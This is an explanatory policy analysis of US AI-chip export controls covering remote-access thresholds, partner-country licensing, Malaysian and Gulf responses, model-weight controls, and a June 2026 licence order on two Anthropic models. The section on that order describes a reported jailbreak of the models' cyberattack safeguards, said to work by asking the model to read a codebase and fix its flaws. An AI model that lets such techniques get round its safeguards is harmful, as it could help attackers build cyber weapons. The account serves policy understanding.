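Aggregate TPP is the sum of each chip's TPP, according to the EAR's instructions for licence applications, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total 11,984,824, just under the 12,000,000 threshold, and the 758th brings the total to 12,000,656. These chips usually come eight to a server, so the 95th server takes the total over the threshold. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it.

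The threshold is low for a large cloud provider, but a Chinese company could still train a model in the class of V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, without its provider reaching the threshold. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 in 2024, on a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At that rate, 757 H100s would need about five months. The leading models of 2026 take far more computing.

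The count also depends on how the provider arranges its sites and customers. The examples below all use H200s and leave aside the separate licence requirement for five named countries, including Malaysia.

| Chips rented to Chinese-owned companies | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 757 at one site, one customer | 11,984,824 | No |
| 758 at one site, one customer | 12,000,656 | Yes |
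| 500 at each of two separate sites | 7,916,000 per site | No |
| 500 at each of two linked sites | 15,832,000 | Yes |
| 900 at one site, one customer | 14,248,800 | Yes |
| 900 at one site, split equally among three customers | 4,749,600 each; 14,248,800 together | Yes, if the provider must add them up |

"Linked data centers" are facilities networked so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. According to Morrison Foerster, digital links are enough, so the sites can be far apart. Big cloud providers routinely shift work between sites when one is busy. A provider's ten modest data centres across Europe could therefore count as one, and 76 H200s at each for Chinese-owned customers would then exceed the limit.

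BIS's explanation leaves open whether the threshold applies to each customer or to the data centre's combined business with customers headquartered in the D:5 countries or Macau. It refers in one place to computing power for "companies" headquartered there and in another to computing power for "an entity". In the three-customer case, the unrelated firms have 300 chips each, which puts them well below the threshold individually but above it together. The combined reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise a Chinese company could divide its order among friendly firms, so a cautious provider will count the three firms' chips together.

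It's also hard to say how much computing power a customer is using when customers share the same chips. If a Chinese customer normally uses 100 of a cloud's 5,000 H200s, but its contract allows it to use any that are free, the provider could count 100 chips or all 5,000. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for D:5 and Macau customers from everyone else's. That would give the provider a figure it can defend, but it would also leave some chips idle.

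TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not appear to account for how long the chips run. A customer that runs 757 chips all year stays below it, while one that runs 758 for an afternoon would seem to exceed it.

### When the use changes after the sale

A data centre that bought its chips for other customers may need a licence to rent them to a Chinese company years later. If a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H200s for European customers and in 2028 agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a company from Beijing, the chips don't move, but the EAR treat a change of use within a country as a transfer. The operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, therefore needs a licence. This applies even if the operator bought the servers second-hand and took no part in the original sale.

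Section 744.24 has no de minimis level, the usual allowance for small amounts of controlled U.S. content. A foreign-made computing system that sells for $50 million and contains $8 million of controlled American chips has 16% controlled content, which is below the usual 25% limit and would ordinarily leave the system outside the EAR. Under section 744.24, however, the American chips inside it still need a licence if a reseller knows that the system will serve Chinese-owned companies above the threshold. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision.

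### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that selects which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption could greatly benefit ByteDance, because TikTok is built around a feed of recommendations.

A provider that wants to use the exception has to know what its customer runs as well as who the customer is, because the same H200 can rank videos or train a language model. Cloud providers generally promise not to look inside their customers' work, so many would have to rely on a written assurance and on indirect signs such as network traffic, which looks very different for a recommendation service answering millions of users than for a long training run. The two uses are also becoming harder to tell apart as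 companies build language models into their recommendation systems.

### Deadlines for existing services and goods in transit

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to these customers before 19 November have 90 days from that date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by the deadline is not enough. The schedule is tight because an operator must first identify its customers' parent companies, and BIS must then review the application case by case with other departments.

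Under the rule, data centres that miss the date will "face future export restrictions", which is an unusual penalty. BIS may have chosen this wording because continuing an existing service involves no new shipment or change of use that BIS could treat as an unlicensed transfer. The threat is still serious, since a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will not stay competitive for long.

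A savings clause gives shipments that were already en route and meet its conditions a 30-day grace period, which ends on 19 December if it runs from the effective date. It does not cover an order that was still in the seller's warehouse with no carrier booked.

### Were the earlier deployments legal?

The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese-owned companies remote access. That status still matters to a provider that has since dropped its Chinese customers, because the new licence requirement would not affect it but an old violation could.

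The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It says exporters already need a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for entities headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau. Much could depend on the word "for". If a Malaysian provider bought 5,000 chips to fill a contract with a single Beijing company, an official could argue that the seller had exported them for that company and so had needed a licence even under the existing rules.

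The providers have the better evidence. Wiley Rein concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that, before November 2026, the controls did not bar data centres from offering such remote access. Lawler's bill rested on the same premise. In its May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test, BIS did not ask bona fide data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). BIS would also have had little need to add a new section, with a 90-day grace period for existing services, if the old section had already covered those services.

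The 2009 opinion and the May guidance do not protect all firms equally. The 2009 opinion concerns the service, and a provider could have been free to rent out its chips even if the seller of those chips had broken the rules. The May guidance protected only operators whose activities were "consistent with the EAR", and only "until further notice". If a sale violated the EAR, General Prohibition Ten could also apply to a firm that later repairs or buys the servers knowing of the violation.

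### What providers must learn about customers and resellers

A cloud provider used to need only a customer's name, a payment method and a check against the sanctions lists. To know whether section 744.24 applies, it now has to trace each sizeable customer to its ultimate parent and keep a running total of the computing power that all D:5 and Macau customers can access. It has to do this even if it has no such customers and wants none, because a Chinese company can take over an existing German customer.

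Resellers make compliance much harder because the rule covers indirect access. Suppose a Dutch provider rents 1,000 H200s to a Singaporean reseller with no Chinese owners, and the reseller sublets 800 of them, totaling 12,665,600 TPP, to a company in Hangzhou. The provider deals only with the reseller, so to find out about the Hangzhou company it needs a contractual right to see the reseller's customer list. The reseller may not want to show that list to a supplier that could poach its customers.

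The chip seller must also consider whom the data centre will serve, even if the data centre has not yet signed its tenants. Under the EAR's broad definition of knowledge, a server maker could not rely on a bland assurance from a start-up whose only advertised clients are in Shenzhen. But the knowledge test applies at the time of the transaction. If the seller asked, got a credible answer and saw no red flags, the data centre's operator is mainly responsible for a later change of use.

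The law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) that the January policy on chips for China already made buyers screen their own customers for unauthorised remote access. Those buyers had agreed to the checks in exchange for a licence, whereas the November rule requires similar checks from providers worldwide that may never have dealt with BIS.

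### The government's case and the objections

BIS argues that remote access gives a Chinese company much the same capability as owning the chips. It cites the same military dangers as it did for the headquarters test, and adds cyber-espionage and disinformation. If the headquarters test is worth having, it makes little sense to let a company rent abroad the chips it may not buy there. Anyone who thinks the test is too crude will object to the new control for the same reason.

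There are also more specific objections to how the rule works. Providers have to measure something their systems were not built to measure, and they could make honest mistakes because of how the rule treats shared capacity and linked sites. Much of the cost falls on firms with little or no Chinese business, which have to document that they are below the threshold. A large American cloud company can spread that cost over millions of customers, but a small provider in Thailand with 1,000 chips cannot, and it may turn away any firm with a Chinese surname on the company register, even one that has nothing to do with China.

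Enforcement is the weakest part. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot tell by looking at them who is logged in. A Chinese company could also rent 700 H200s from each of four unrelated providers, for a total of 2,800 chips. Each provider would be supplying 11,082,400 TPP, which is below the threshold. Training one large model across four separate sites is slow and difficult, so the threshold still hinders the biggest training runs. The threshold does much less to stop a company from running a finished model, because each user's request can go to a different site.

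BIS relies partly on deterrence to make up for this. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements. It also says it may add foreign firms involved in evasion to the Entity List. A provider that depends on Nvidia for its next order has much more to lose from these measures than a shell company that plans to rent out one batch of chips and then disappear.

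China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up computing power as key subjects for comment. In early December, the BIS home page listed the rule, FAQs and reporting instructions, but no amendment. If BIS decides to change the threshold, it will have about four weeks after the comment period ends before existing providers need their licences.

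## What the regulations say: partner countries

When no Chinese company is involved in a sale, the licence requirement depends first on the destination country and then, in some countries, on where the buyer's parent has its headquarters. A Malaysian bank now needs U.S. approval to receive AI servers for its own use, even if it has no Chinese owners. A German bank doesn't need approval, and neither does an American bank's branch in Kuala Lumpur, as long as the branch's supplier files some reports.

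### Which destinations need a licence

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Country Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, such as Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Pakistan. A country can be in several groups. China, for example, is in D:1, D:4 and the arms-embargo group, D:5.

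In October 2023 BIS required licences for AI chips going to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from a few members, such as Israel, that also belonged to a group of closer partners. The AI Diffusion Rule then replaced this with a worldwide requirement. When BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure how much of the 2023 requirement still applied. In May 2026 BIS settled part of the question by confirming that chips going to Chinese-owned buyers in places such as Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Malaysia still needed a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* noted that the pause was narrower than some companies may have assumed. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restores the requirement for all three groups.

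The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS could name these countries whether or not they were in a D group. The requirement covers transfers within them as well as shipments to them. For example, a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, needs a U.S. licence to sell its used H200 servers to a Malaysian university.

This table shows the result for an H200 server if the buyer is not on the Entity List and will not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

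| Destination | Headquarters of the buyer's ultimate parent | Licence needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, Japan, Australia | Outside the D:5 countries and Macau | No |
| Germany, Japan, Australia | China | Yes |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | United States | No, if the seller files the required reports |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Anywhere else | Yes |
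| Saudi Arabia, Kazakhstan | Anywhere, including the United States | Yes |
| China | Anywhere | Yes |

The destination of an export is the country where the chips are going, not the country on the invoice. If a Singapore office buys servers for a site in Osaka, the destination is Japan, although the seller still has to find out who owns the buyer. Nvidia reported that customers billed through Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue in the year to January 2025, but that shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%.

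The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Secretary of Commerce may also add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A company planning a data centre in India or the Philippines, with chips due in 2028, therefore has to allow for a new licence requirement that might apply by then.

An ordinary Malaysian-owned buyer would benefit from the presumption of approval that BIS adopted in October 2023. But BIS put Malaysia on the list because it sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" there, so officials have reason to ask more questions about the application.

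### The exclusion for American companies

In the five countries, an American buyer avoids the licence requirement only if the exporter, reexporter or transferor reports the transaction. A Taiwanese manufacturer that ships servers to an American cloud company in Johor must therefore file the report, although its customer benefits. If it does not, it has made an unlicensed shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a web page for these "Exclusion Note" submissions and warns that the instructions may change, so a seller should check them for each shipment.

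A data centre often has one company that owns the building and another that uses the computers. If an American cloud company rents a hall from a Malaysian landlord and buys its own servers to put there, the sale should qualify for the exclusion because the American company both receives and uses the servers. It is less clear whether the sale qualifies if the landlord buys the servers and leases them to the American company. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering qualifying American "ultimate consignees or end users", and here the consignee is Malaysian while the end user is American, so a careful seller would ask BIS before shipping.

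Investment funds cause another problem. An operator run from Sydney may be able to claim an American ultimate parent if a New York investment firm owns most of it, but a similar operator that belongs to a Canadian pension fund cannot. This is true even if both run identical buildings in Johor with the same customers and security.

The exclusion lifts only the requirement for the five countries. An American company that builds in Saudi Arabia still needs a licence for its chips. An American operator in Malaysia also needs a licence if it rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese-owned customers, because the remote-access control is separate.

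This arrangement gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage. They can fill a new site in Thailand with chips while a Thai, Japanese or French competitor waits for a licence from BIS. A Thai start-up can rent computing power from the American company without a licence, so the rule restricts who can sell computing power in Thailand more than what people there can use. BIS has a security argument for the difference, since U.S. investigators can reach American parent companies more easily. That argument is less persuasive for a large Japanese company, whose government cooperates closely with Washington.

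### Approval in advance for a data centre

An operator that expects many shipments may prefer to have the whole site approved once. BIS has run a Validated End User programme since 2007, originally for trusted factories in China, and opened it to data centres in October 2024. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes how the data-centre version worked when BIS introduced it:

1. The operator applies, and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all have to approve.
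2. The operator agrees to on-site inspections, extensive physical and computer security, and regular reports. The host government may also have to give assurances.
3. BIS adds the operator's name and the site's location to the EAR.
4. American exporters can then ship the approved items to the site without an individual licence for each order.

The programme requires most of the work at the start. This could save a great deal of time for a campus that will receive chips every quarter for five years, and customers can see in a public regulation that the site has approval. A small operator that wants to buy 50 servers once would do better to have its supplier apply for an ordinary licence. Because the programme requires assurances from the host government, a well-run company can fail to qualify if its government will not cooperate.

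BIS can withdraw the status. In August 2025 it announced that it would remove the Chinese factories of Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean memory-chip makers, from the original programme at the end of that year. Both companies had planned around their status and then needed new permission to keep supplying those factories. The AI Diffusion Rule had already replaced the data-centre programme with two new authorisations. BIS amended the relevant part of the EAR again when it rescinded that rule, so an operator has to work from the current text of Part 748, not the 2024 description.

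### The Gulf states

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to build some of the world's largest data centres, and both have negotiated directly with the US government. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the UAE agreed to align its security rules more closely with those of the United States and to prevent diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as the ones it would build at home. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025.

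These agreements set political terms but do not themselves authorise shipments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department separately authorised sales to two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Even at the older B200's TPP of about 36,000 per chip, that comes to 1.26 billion TPP for each company. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated 790 million TPP to each middle-tier country through 2027.

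On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it was easing export controls for the UAE. That could mean a move to another country group, a new licence exception or only a more favourable review of applications, and an exporter's duties differ greatly between them. For example, an exporter could ship under a new exception once it met the conditions, but would still have to apply and wait under a more favourable review. An exporter needs the operative text, and the exact products and buyers it covers, before it changes anything in response to the announcement.

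The November remote-access control came later and also applies to data centres in Abu Dhabi.

Saudi Arabia was not part of the July announcement. It belongs to group D:4, so AI chips going there need a licence. Humain's approval does not cover other Saudi buyers. Gulf states can make offers that an ordinary applicant cannot, such as investing in the United States and having their governments police the site. Critics worry that this makes licensing a matter of bargaining. A mid-sized company in Jordan, which is also in D:4, needs the same licence but has no head of state to negotiate for it.

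### How Malaysia has responded

Of the five newly named countries, Malaysia has a particularly large stake in the rule. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). CNA also reported analysts' warnings that closer scrutiny of chips could slow the industry's growth. Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reported that investment in data centres and cloud computing reached RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026.

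Investors reacted at once. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that investors associate with the data-centre boom, fell by as much as 19.35% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). The fall shows that shareholders were frightened, but not that any customer had cancelled an order. Mustaffa described a slower effect, with investors and lenders reassessing projects in Johor, the state next to Singapore, and said those that depended on Chinese demand were the most exposed. These projects face both new controls, because a Malaysian owner needs a licence to get the chips and may need another to rent them to the intended customers.

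On 12 November, days before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). After the release, he told operators to comply. He also asked Washington for clarification and said Malaysia was investigating alleged re-exports (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had heard officially from the United States. The rule would already be in force by then, so an operator that waited for the ministry's letter could break it.

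Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has been less accommodating. He said Malaysia accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He also said Malaysia had to consider the role of American companies in its semiconductor industry. The difficulty with his position is that Malaysia cannot make BIS license chips for a Japanese or Chinese investor, even if it approves the investor's building. On 6 December Anwar called the matter "quite worrying" but under control, and two ministers are to assess its effects, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

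The United States can press a government that does too little with import restrictions and new chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with a lower status in the U.S. export control system. This could have effects far beyond AI, because many licence exceptions depend on a country's group. If a country moved to a less trusted group, exports of machine tools or laboratory equipment to it could need new licences. BIS says it may also temporarily ban exports to foreign persons involved in evasion.

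The word "tolerate" might or might not cover a government that investigates slowly or has no law against a resale that only the United States forbids. Import restrictions are a serious threat to Malaysia, which packages and tests a large share of the world's chips. In January 2026 the United States imposed tariffs on certain advanced chips after the Commerce Department investigated how semiconductor imports affect national security.

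### Why one shipment can need two licences

A server under U.S. jurisdiction is also subject to the law of the country it leaves. If a Japanese company sells H200 servers from its site in Johor, Malaysia, to a customer in Jakarta, the sale is a reexport to Indonesia under the EAR, and the company needs a licence from BIS. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a permit to export high-performance AI chips of U.S. origin or move them through the country, and companies must give the authorities at least 30 days' notice. The company needs both approvals, and neither government is bound by the other's decision.

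Malaysia's permit requirement applies to "U.S.-origin" chips. But under the EAR, an Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is generally not "U.S.-origin", although it is subject to U.S. rules. Malaysia presumably meant to cover Nvidia's chips wherever they are made, since otherwise the requirement would exclude most of the trade.

Other governments have their own systems:

| Jurisdiction | Main law | Notable features |
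| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 | A common list, but member states issue the licences and can add national controls |
| Netherlands | The EU regulation and national orders | Controls on chipmaking equipment from 2023, extended in 2024 and 2025 |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | 23 types of chipmaking equipment added in 2023; a list of foreign end users of concern |
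| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | A list of strategic goods, and permits for unlisted goods that could help make weapons |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | A list of restricted foreign organisations, to which it added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | The 2025 permit for AI chips |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act | A list based on international agreements, and controls on unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction |

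The differences arise partly because the systems were built for different purposes. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Allen and Goldston, 2025), explains that most allied systems grew out of international agreements to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adds products to its list only if every member, including Russia, agrees. The United States built its AI controls outside these agreements.

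Allen and Goldston compared countries' powers to control listed products, named users, particular uses, and services provided by their own citizens and companies. Allies could generally restrict some advanced chips and equipment beyond the international lists, but they often had nothing like the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. Taiwan narrowed the gap in one important place three months after the study, when it listed Huawei and SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker.

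The older lists can also control a weaker AI server more tightly than a better one. The Wassenaar limit for powerful computers is 70 weighted trillion operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for weather forecasts and nuclear simulations. A server with eight H200s exceeds that limit. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s performs only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, because Nvidia gave up 64-bit speed to make the chip faster at AI. A European exporter might therefore need a local licence for the older server but not the newer one, unless another entry on its list applies, while U.S. rules cover both.

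Singapore cooperates with U.S. export controls without copying them into its own law. In February 2025 a minister told parliament that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures, but would not let companies use their ties to Singapore to evade them. That month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about the final user. Prosecutors could bring these charges under existing fraud law, without a Singaporean ban on the chips.

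Allen and Goldston therefore concluded that missing legal powers explain only part of the gap between allies and the United States. Some governments have too few inspectors, and some do not want to act. Allied cooperation matters most for chipmaking equipment, where the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among others, from one of its new controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Countries with strict controls of their own can thus sometimes spare their companies from needing a second licence from the United States.

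### When compliance breaks Chinese law

Complying with U.S. export controls can create legal risk for a company in China. Under rules from January 2021, China's commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with a foreign law that the ministry considers an unjustified intrusion. Anyone who loses money because a company complied anyway may sue it in a Chinese court. The ministry can grant a company an exemption, but the company must apply and give its reasons.

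The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which followed in June 2021, does not depend on such an order. It forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and it lets the injured party sue. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked violating the EAR, because Huawei had probably obtained them in breach of U.S. rules. China's commerce ministry replied in May 2025 that anyone who carried out or assisted the American measures might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

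A cloud provider with offices in both Singapore and Shanghai would face this conflict under the November rule. If it cuts off a Beijing customer for lack of a U.S. licence, the customer could argue in a Chinese court that the provider helped enforce a discriminatory measure. If it continues the service, it could lose access to Nvidia's chips. A contract that allows the provider to suspend service when it lacks a necessary licence would help, though a Chinese court might not accept that as a defence. Asking only Chinese customers about their ownership could also cause offence.

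The danger depends heavily on what a company has in China. A Chinese court could seize a great deal from a South Korean electronics group with several factories in China, but little from a Norwegian data centre with no staff, property or suppliers there. Beijing can also retaliate without going to court. In October 2025, after the Dutch government intervened in the management of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers that had played no part in the dispute soon warned of shortages. Allen and Goldston noted that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened countries that considered joining the U.S. controls.

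### Whether partners will stay with American chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release on the November rule that the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. On this view, licensing allows supply to continue. The government can approve large sales to G42 because it can attach conditions, and it has less reason to cut off a country that prevents smuggling. Malaysia's permit and its plans for a monitoring law fit this account, as does the treatment of Germany and Japan, where most buyers need no licence for the chips.

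The opposing argument is about reliability. A Malaysian operator has seen the worldwide Diffusion Rule introduced and then dropped, followed by a new requirement that took effect within days of its release. Even if BIS approves every application, the operator cannot promise its customers a date, so it may buy some Chinese chips as insurance. This is plausible because in May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Huawei's Ascend chips, although the government withdrew the statement within about a day.

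Switching would be hard in the short run. Developers have written much of their software for Nvidia's chips, Chinese manufacturers have a large home market to supply, and the BIS warning about Ascend chips makes them a legal risk for any company that also needs American technology. These obstacles give Washington time. They are weaker, however, for an operator whose customers are mostly Chinese and already use Huawei's chips at home, and such an operator is also the least likely to get a licence for Nvidia chips.

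## What the regulations say: AI models and technical knowledge

Even an AI laboratory that never ships a chip copies files to overseas offices, answers prompts from customers abroad and employs engineers who are not American. The EAR have covered software, source code and unpublished technical data for decades. Tech Policy Press, an online publication, explains that they fit a running model poorly because they are designed for transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another. A customer can use a commercial model without receiving a copy of it.

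### ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights

In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS created ECCN 4E091 to control the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is some 70 million chip-hours, or 25 times what DeepSeek reported for V3.

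The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose to control model weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, and a competitor can usually reconstruct them more easily than it can train new weights. BIS saw some risk of theft even when a trusted company stored the weights in an allied country.

Licensing under 4E091 depended on where a model's weights went. A laboratory would have needed a licence or an exception to copy its weights to a server in Dubai, but not to answer a prompt from Dubai on a server in Virginia, because the weights would have stayed in Virginia.

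Published weights were outside the control because the EAR do not apply to technology or software that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also gives the practical reason that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so a Chinese company could have loosened the U.S. control by publishing a strong enough model of its own.

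BIS never enforced 4E091, but the entry stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. The law firm Pillsbury observed that, in the meantime, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. The control list no longer has an entry written for unpublished model weights, but those held in the United States are still subject to the EAR, so a laboratory must check who will receive them and for what use.

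### How BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter

BIS can require a licence without an entry on the control list. Several sections of the EAR let it tell a company directly that it needs a licence for a particular item, customer or use, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect on receipt, without a published rule or public comments. It binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor can go on selling a similar product.

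Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular Chinese customers, often before issuing a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before BIS released its first chip rule. In May 2025 BIS sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China, and withdrew them within about six weeks.

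S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce can therefore impose a licence requirement alone, but a company applying for a licence must also satisfy those departments.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring either of its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The requirement included deemed exports. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026).

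The order covered foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the company's account and that of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it could make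 a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that outside testers, government bodies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly.

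Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the government has not published its tests. Kessler told the committee that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does the assessments. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the problem minor. It also conceded that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually, which gives some support to officials who would rather judge a model by what it can do with its safeguards off. But if GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities, a letter to one company did little to keep them from foreign intelligence services.

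On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the legal basis of the order, the evidence for it and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June. It let listed trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 without a licence, and it allowed Anthropic's foreign staff to work with the model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

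On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

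### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick's letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, under which BIS can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. The letter restricted exports, reexports and transfers, so the letter's effect depends largely on whether giving someone access to a model counts as any of these.

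Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable is probably not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal something about the technology, and that potential access alone is not enough. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. Mayer Brown adds that in June 2026 BIS still had on its website its old opinions excluding cloud services from the EAR.

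The government's best counterargument may be distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a rival can extract much of a model's ability through ordinary access, the distinction between using the model and obtaining its technology seems weaker. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from it. That is a fair reading of the rule, but distillation remains a practical problem.

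Rozenshtein suggests that the government could also argue that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. The user plainly receives the answer, which avoids the argument about release. But harmless answers, such as a soup recipe, are not controlled technology, so this theory supports a ban on all foreign access only if the company's filters can't block the dangerous ones. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that those answers would help to make.

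The order was also much broader than the section it relied on. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the letter barred even a Canadian accountant from using Fable. One practical argument for this breadth is that a Russian officer can open an account through a front company in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but calls a requirement covering every foreign person unprecedented.

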